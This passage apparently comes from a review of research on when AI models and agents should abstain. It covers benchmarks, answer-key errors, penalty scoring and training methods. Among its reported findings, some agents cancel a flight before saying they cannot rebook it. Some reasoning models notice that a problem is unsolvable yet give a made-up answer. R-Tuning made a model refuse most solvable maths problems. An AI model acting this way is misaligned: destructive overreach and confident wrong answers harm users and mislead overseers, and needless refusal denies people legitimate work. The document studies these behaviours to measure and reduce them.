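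*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as booking flights, abstain when they should. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, the agent should carry out one task and, for the other, decline or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, which may be in the request, the tools or the data. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability q handles both correctly with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

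The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues checked the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message. Some agents cancelled a flight, found they could not book the replacement, and only then said they could not complete the task. Checking only the final message might have counted this as an abstention.

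An agent can fail a pair because it lacks the skill for the task it should carry out, not because it misjudged when to refuse. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often agents declined the second task when they handled the first correctly. Paired accuracy also penalizes refusing to book a flight as much as wrongly cancelling one, so a buyer who cares more about one kind of failure needs a separate rate for each.

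### Faulty answer keys

All these scores depend on the test's answer key being right. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, found many errors in the answer keys of Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, three widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks. One question asked for the acres burned in North Carolina in 2006, but the key's query filtered for New York, so a system that wrote the right query would lose credit for it.

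The researchers found these errors with a program that checks SQL without using an answer key. A language model invents a small database and works out what the answer to the question should be. The program then runs the query on that database and compares the results. It rejected 1,067 of the benchmarks' own reference queries. The researchers checked a sample of 90 by hand:

| What the checker did | Rejected reference queries | Checked by hand | Faulty |
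|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the reference query but accepted a model's query | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| Rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 |

Of the 90, 63 (70%) were faulty, including 42 wrong queries and 19 ambiguous questions. The paper's abstract attributes over two-thirds of "generator failures" to flawed labels, apparently on the basis of this sample, but the sample consisted of reference queries that the checker had rejected, not cases in which a model had failed. Allowing for the sizes of the groups, the researchers estimate that 674 of the 1,067 (63%) were faulty, with a 99% confidence interval from 359 to 910. That would be about one in six of the questions in the three test sets, and the checker may have missed others.

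Some faulty queries return the right result by luck. The BIRD query for the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, counts rows instead of different cities. The result is correct for Orange County, where no city appears twice, but would be wrong for Loudoun County, which has 36 rows and 16 cities. A model that made the same mistake would get credit for the Orange County question.

Penalties magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. When the key marks a right answer wrong, the system loses the point it should have earned plus the penalty L, for a total loss of 1 + L. Suppose a system answers 100 questions correctly, but the key marks 15 of its answers wrong. It scores 85 at L = 0, 40 at L = 3 and −50 at L = 9. At L = 9, this perfect system scores lower than one that never answers. A test with severe penalties therefore needs a key with far fewer errors than a test of plain accuracy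 does.

### Choosing a system at a given penalty

Alrashed and colleagues also used their checkers to decide when a text-to-SQL system should abstain. One checker was the test with an invented database. Another translated the query back into English and compared it with the question, and a third simply asked a language model whether the query was right. The table shows the original system and two combinations. The researchers calculated the scores for L = 1 and L = 2, and the other two follow from coverage and precision:

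| System | Coverage | Precision | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 73.0% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Answers if the invented-database test or the direct check accepts | 94.2% | 75.4% | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Answers only if all three accept | 59.2% | 83.1% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Each of the three systems outscores the other two at some penalty. Per 100 questions, requiring all three checkers to accept removes about 17 wrong answers and 24 right ones, so it scores better than answering everything only if the penalty L is above about 1.4. Never answering beats all three systems at any penalty above about 4.9, which includes TrustSQL's middle penalty of 10.

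The precision figures are probably too low, because they rely on the benchmarks' own answer keys, some of which are wrong. After allowing for these errors, the researchers estimate that the invented-database test wrongly rejects about 4% of correct queries, rather than the 17% they first measured, and still accepts about 41% of incorrect ones.

Alrashed and colleagues recommend reporting coverage and precision separately so that each buyer can apply their own penalty. A buyer would also need to know how long the checks take, which no score in the table includes. Translating the query back into English and testing it on an invented database together take over 90 seconds per question.

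## How well language models abstain in tests, and whether training helps

Most of the tests described so far cover one kind of question, such as database questions or short facts. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions from fields as different as medicine, ethics and mathematics, and gave them to 20 language models. More than 35,000 of the questions call for abstention, for six kinds of reason:

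| Reason to abstain | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Is there life on other planets? |
| The premise is false | Who governs the state of Chicago? |
| The model's information may be out of date | Who won last week's election? |
| The answer depends on personal views | Which is the nicest city in Ohio? |
| The supplied context lacks a necessary detail | A word problem with a missing price |
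| The user's intent is unclear | What is the size of Ohio? |

The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it withheld a definite answer, whether the model said "I don't know", asked for details or pointed out the flaw. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

How often models abstained varied widely, from almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer to almost never on one set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar averages.

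Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on maths and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

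The cause may be how developers train such models. Tülu 3's developers released the model at successive stages of training. In the first two stages, the model imitates good responses and then learns which of two responses people prefer. Both stages improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this kind of reward biases models towards definite answers.

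These results describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and the 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models. Later tests used different questions, so they cannot show exactly how much has changed, but models still often fail to abstain. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a mix of open and closed models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. In *PremiseSQL*, which included models from late 2026, the best model detected about half the flaws when given no warning.

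### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

A model that answers an unsolvable problem may have missed the flaw, or it may have noticed the flaw and answered anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tried to distinguish these cases in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used competition maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information. The prompt included instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems.

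In some failures, the model made up the missing information and gave an answer. In the others, it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after identifying the problem as unsolvable.

To find out what the models had recognised, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at points such as the word "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had originally run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one of these points. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unsolvable, and a high share of the explanations were right. These explanations are weaker evidence, because the request reveals that the problem is flawed.

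The researchers also trained probes to separate solvable from unsolvable problems using the models' internal states. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed, ending above 80% for most models. The training problems came in solvable and unsolvable pairs, so the probes could not rely on differences in topic. A probe can show that a model's internal state contains information about solvability, but not that the model uses it.

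The remedy runs the probe while the model is reasoning. If the estimated probability that the problem is unsolvable passes a threshold, a program inserts an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if any step depends on missing information. It also ends the reasoning early. The results, before and after, were:

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems | Solved solvable problems |
|---|---|---|
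| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

When the program ended the reasoning early without the inserted instruction, the models invented answers more often than they had before. With the instruction, abstention on a second, simpler set of word problems rose by 7 to 30 percentage points from a higher starting level. Both sets contain only mathematics, so the tests do not show whether the probes would work on other subjects.

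Gu and colleagues found the same gap by using a language model to examine the written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on problems with missing information and rewarded it for handling them correctly. Abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the model identified the missing information in its reasoning in 77.8% of cases, so it still answered some questions after detecting the flaw. The researchers then trained models to label each question answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. With this method, models abstained nearly every time they detected missing information.

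### Accuracy and abstention on a knowledge test

AA-Omniscience tests whether models can detect gaps in their own knowledge. Its questions have right answers, but a model may not have learned them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that maintains the test, released a harder version in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy.

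The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of L = 1. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right and a net score of 67. So it got about 12% wrong, and abstained or gave partial answers on the other 9%.

The page also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is about 12/21, or 57%. Only about 13% of its answers were wrong, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

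Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Neither has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so with so few errors, neither got more than about 66% of the questions right. If one of them got 60% right, it would have got 1.6% wrong, and would outscore Claude Fable 5.2 whenever the penalty for a wrong answer was above about 1.8.

A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate by refusing almost everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%.

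More accurate models do not reliably abstain better. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The best results on both measures have since improved, even on a new, harder version of the test, but they still belong to different models.

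Other tests also show no consistent link between accuracy and good abstention. In AbstentionBench, models that answered more maths problems correctly also abstained better on unanswerable ones, but the reverse was true for questions about recent events. In *VB* (2026), a test of reasoning about what is visible in images, GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 14. Gemini had the higher overall score, even though the test gives partial credit for abstaining. As the SimpleQA comparison showed, a model can raise its accuracy by guessing more.

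### Training a model to stop where its knowledge ends

Developers often fine-tune a model on complete reference answers, which may include facts and reasoning steps that the model could not have produced itself. This can teach the model to make confident statements about things it does not know. HALT, which Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) present in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, trains a model only on the parts of its own answers that are right:

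1. The model answers each training prompt, with four worked examples as a guide.
2. A program splits the answer into fragments, such as single facts in a biography or steps in a solution.
3. A larger language model compares the fragments with a reference answer and identifies errors.
4. In a biography, the program deletes the wrong fragments. In a solution, where each step depends on earlier ones, it deletes everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here".
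5. The model trains on the edited answers.

For example, one problem asks what fraction of a rectangle is covered by a triangle with the same base and height. If the model finds the triangle's area correctly but gets the rectangle's wrong, the training answer keeps the triangle's area and ends with "Unsure from here".

Developers can control how cautious the model becomes by sampling several answers to each prompt and choosing which one to edit. Choosing an answer with more errors leaves less text after editing, which trains the model to stop sooner.

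Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama3-70B this way on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming. At the most cautious setting, 87% of the fragments it wrote were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it produced only 25% of the fragments needed for complete answers, down from about 47% after ordinary fine-tuning. For every 100 fragments needed, it wrote roughly 4 wrong ones instead of 45.

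Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain. The researchers also trained models on answers with a random number of fragments cut from the end. On a combined measure of correctness and completeness, HALT scored much higher than this random cutting for biographies and slightly higher for mathematics and programming, but no higher for medicine. The tests covered only the four kinds of task used in training, so they do not show whether a HALT model would stop at the right point when answering, for example, a legal question.

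### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model tries each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this reward:

- r = 1 for a right answer;
- r = 0 for an abstention;
- r = −1 for a wrong answer.

This is again the scoring rule with L = 1. For each question, training compares an attempt's reward with the average across all attempts:

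advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model tries a question eight times and gets two answers right, five wrong and abstains once. The average reward is −3/8, so the abstention has a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the right answers. If it instead gets five right and two wrong, the average is 3/8 and the abstention has a negative advantage. Training therefore favours abstention when wrong attempts outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

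If abstentions earned −1, like wrong answers, all attempts at a question would earn the same reward whenever none was right, so the model would not learn to prefer abstaining.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it use retrieved documents. They then tested it on CRAG and on three other sets of factual questions. A further test used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The table compares the original model with the trained one:

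| Questions | Right | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 92% → 76% |
| NaturalQuestions | 44.9% → 53.7% | 50.7% → 24.9% | 96% → 79% |
| HotpotQA | 44.6% → 52.3% | 49.0% → 14.9% | 94% → 67% |
| MuSiQue | 12.5% → 15.0% | 73.0% → 15.9% | 86% → 31% |
| GSM8K | 83.0% → 84.6% | 16.3% → 12.7% | 99% → 97% |

The gain carried over to all four new sets. Coverage fell most on MuSiQue, where questions require several steps and the original model was usually wrong. Even after training, about a quarter of the answers to CRAG questions were wrong.

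Rewarding abstention did not cause the increase in right answers. When the researchers gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, the model got 60.3% of CRAG questions right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. Treating abstention as neutral therefore reduced right answers by about 4 per 100 questions and wrong answers by about 20. Without retrieved documents, the trained model averaged slightly fewer right answers than the original across the four factual sets (31.0% against 32.1%) and far fewer wrong ones (20.5% against 53.1%).

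Changing the reward for abstention to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold for answering to 75%. On CRAG, this reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also correct ones from 56.6% to 50.5%.

Abstention training can transfer very badly. Another method, R-Tuning, trained the same model to write "I don't know" for training questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, the resulting model refused 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, while the original model could solve 83%.

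### Learning from one unanswerable problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a single problem to train models to abstain. The problem asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. One copy of the model receives an instruction to abstain if a question is unanswerable. Training adjusts a second copy, which does not receive the instruction, to match the first copy's token probabilities, so nobody has to supply the right response.

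After ten training updates, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them, up from none. Instructing the original model to abstain raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 74.8%, with wrongful abstentions on 0.6% of answerable ones.

The test included mathematics, history and graduate-level science questions from AbstentionBench, so the gain carried over to new subjects. On the science questions, abstention nearly tripled, to 72.5%. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained on the now answerable problem, abstention did not improve, so the gain depended on the missing information.

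The researchers also tried six other unanswerable problems as the single training example, and two produced almost no improvement. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, abstained less after the payphone training than with the instruction alone. Like the payphone problem, the unanswerable test questions lacked necessary information, so the results do not show whether the training helps with false premises or matters of opinion.

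### Training a text-to-SQL model to refuse

Based on their tests with *ABISS*, Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that text-to-SQL has more to gain from deciding whether a question can be answered as asked than from translating well-posed questions better. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware NL2SQL*, present BAR-SQL, a method that trains one model to do both. They work at the carmaker Li Auto and started from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. It first learned from about 20,000 synthetic examples, which included requests for clarification and refusals as well as queries. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

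R = 1.5 × accuracy + 1.0 × format + 0.9 × grammar + 0.8 × length.

The accuracy score is 1 for a query that returns the right results, with partial credit for a similar query or similar results. For a refusal or a clarifying question, the accuracy score depends on how closely the reply matches a reference reply in meaning. The format score is 1 if the response has the required layout. The grammar score is 1 for a query that can run, or for a text reply when the reference is also text. The length score is 0, or negative if the response is too long.

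This formula trains the model to recognise questions that call for a refusal or clarification, but not to withhold answers it is likely to get wrong. On an unanswerable question, a refusal that matches the reference earns up to 3.4, while a query that can run earns 1.9. On an answerable question, a refusal earns about 1.0, while a wrong query that can run earns at least 1.9.

Tian and colleagues tested the model on 1,262 questions. These are the rates of correct responses for six of the eight kinds of question:

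| Kind of question | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | BAR-SQL before reinforcement learning | BAR-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 16.1% | 5.6% | 68.8% | 94.5% |
| Needs a missing column | 18.6% | 13.8% | 42.4% | 93.3% |
| Uses an undefined measure | 87.5% | 70.5% | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| Omits a required condition | 17.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary, answerable | 60.6% | 46.5% | 62.3% | 90.8% |
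| Answerable in several steps | 69.7% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 81.7% |

The paper does not report coverage or over-refusal separately, but its success rates imply that BAR-SQL refused at most about 9% of the ordinary questions and 18% of those that needed several steps. Reinforcement learning improved results on both kinds of question, so the model got better at abstaining without producing fewer correct queries.

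The comparison with the general models is less informative because BAR-SQL had already learned the business's rules from thousands of training examples, which came from the same synthetic collection as the test questions. One rule, for instance, requires any question about "net new leads" to specify a car series. The tests do not show whether BAR-SQL would refuse the right questions on another company's database.

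### Comparison with rule-based systems

Even after training, these language models make far more errors than the strictest rule-based systems did in their own tests:

| System | Questions | Coverage | Wrong answers, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRECISE | One geography database | 77.5% | 0% |
| Unanimity rule | The same geography collection | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 42 topics, from memory | About 91% | About 13% |
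| Llama3.1-8B with TruthRL | Factual questions with retrieved documents | 76% | 26% |

The error rates are not directly comparable, because the rule-based systems handled a much narrower range of questions. PRECISE needed a lexicon for each database and would refuse almost everything in AA-Omniscience.

BAR-SQL is closer in scope to a rule-based system. Tian and colleagues generated its basic questions from 1,575 templates and 832 named items, such as cities and car models, each with a fixed piece of SQL. A template system like Wu's could compile many of these questions without a language model. But a language model also reworded the questions and added new requests, such as one for the three months with the most sales leads instead of a monthly count. Wu's system would have to refuse the new requests until somebody wrote templates for them.
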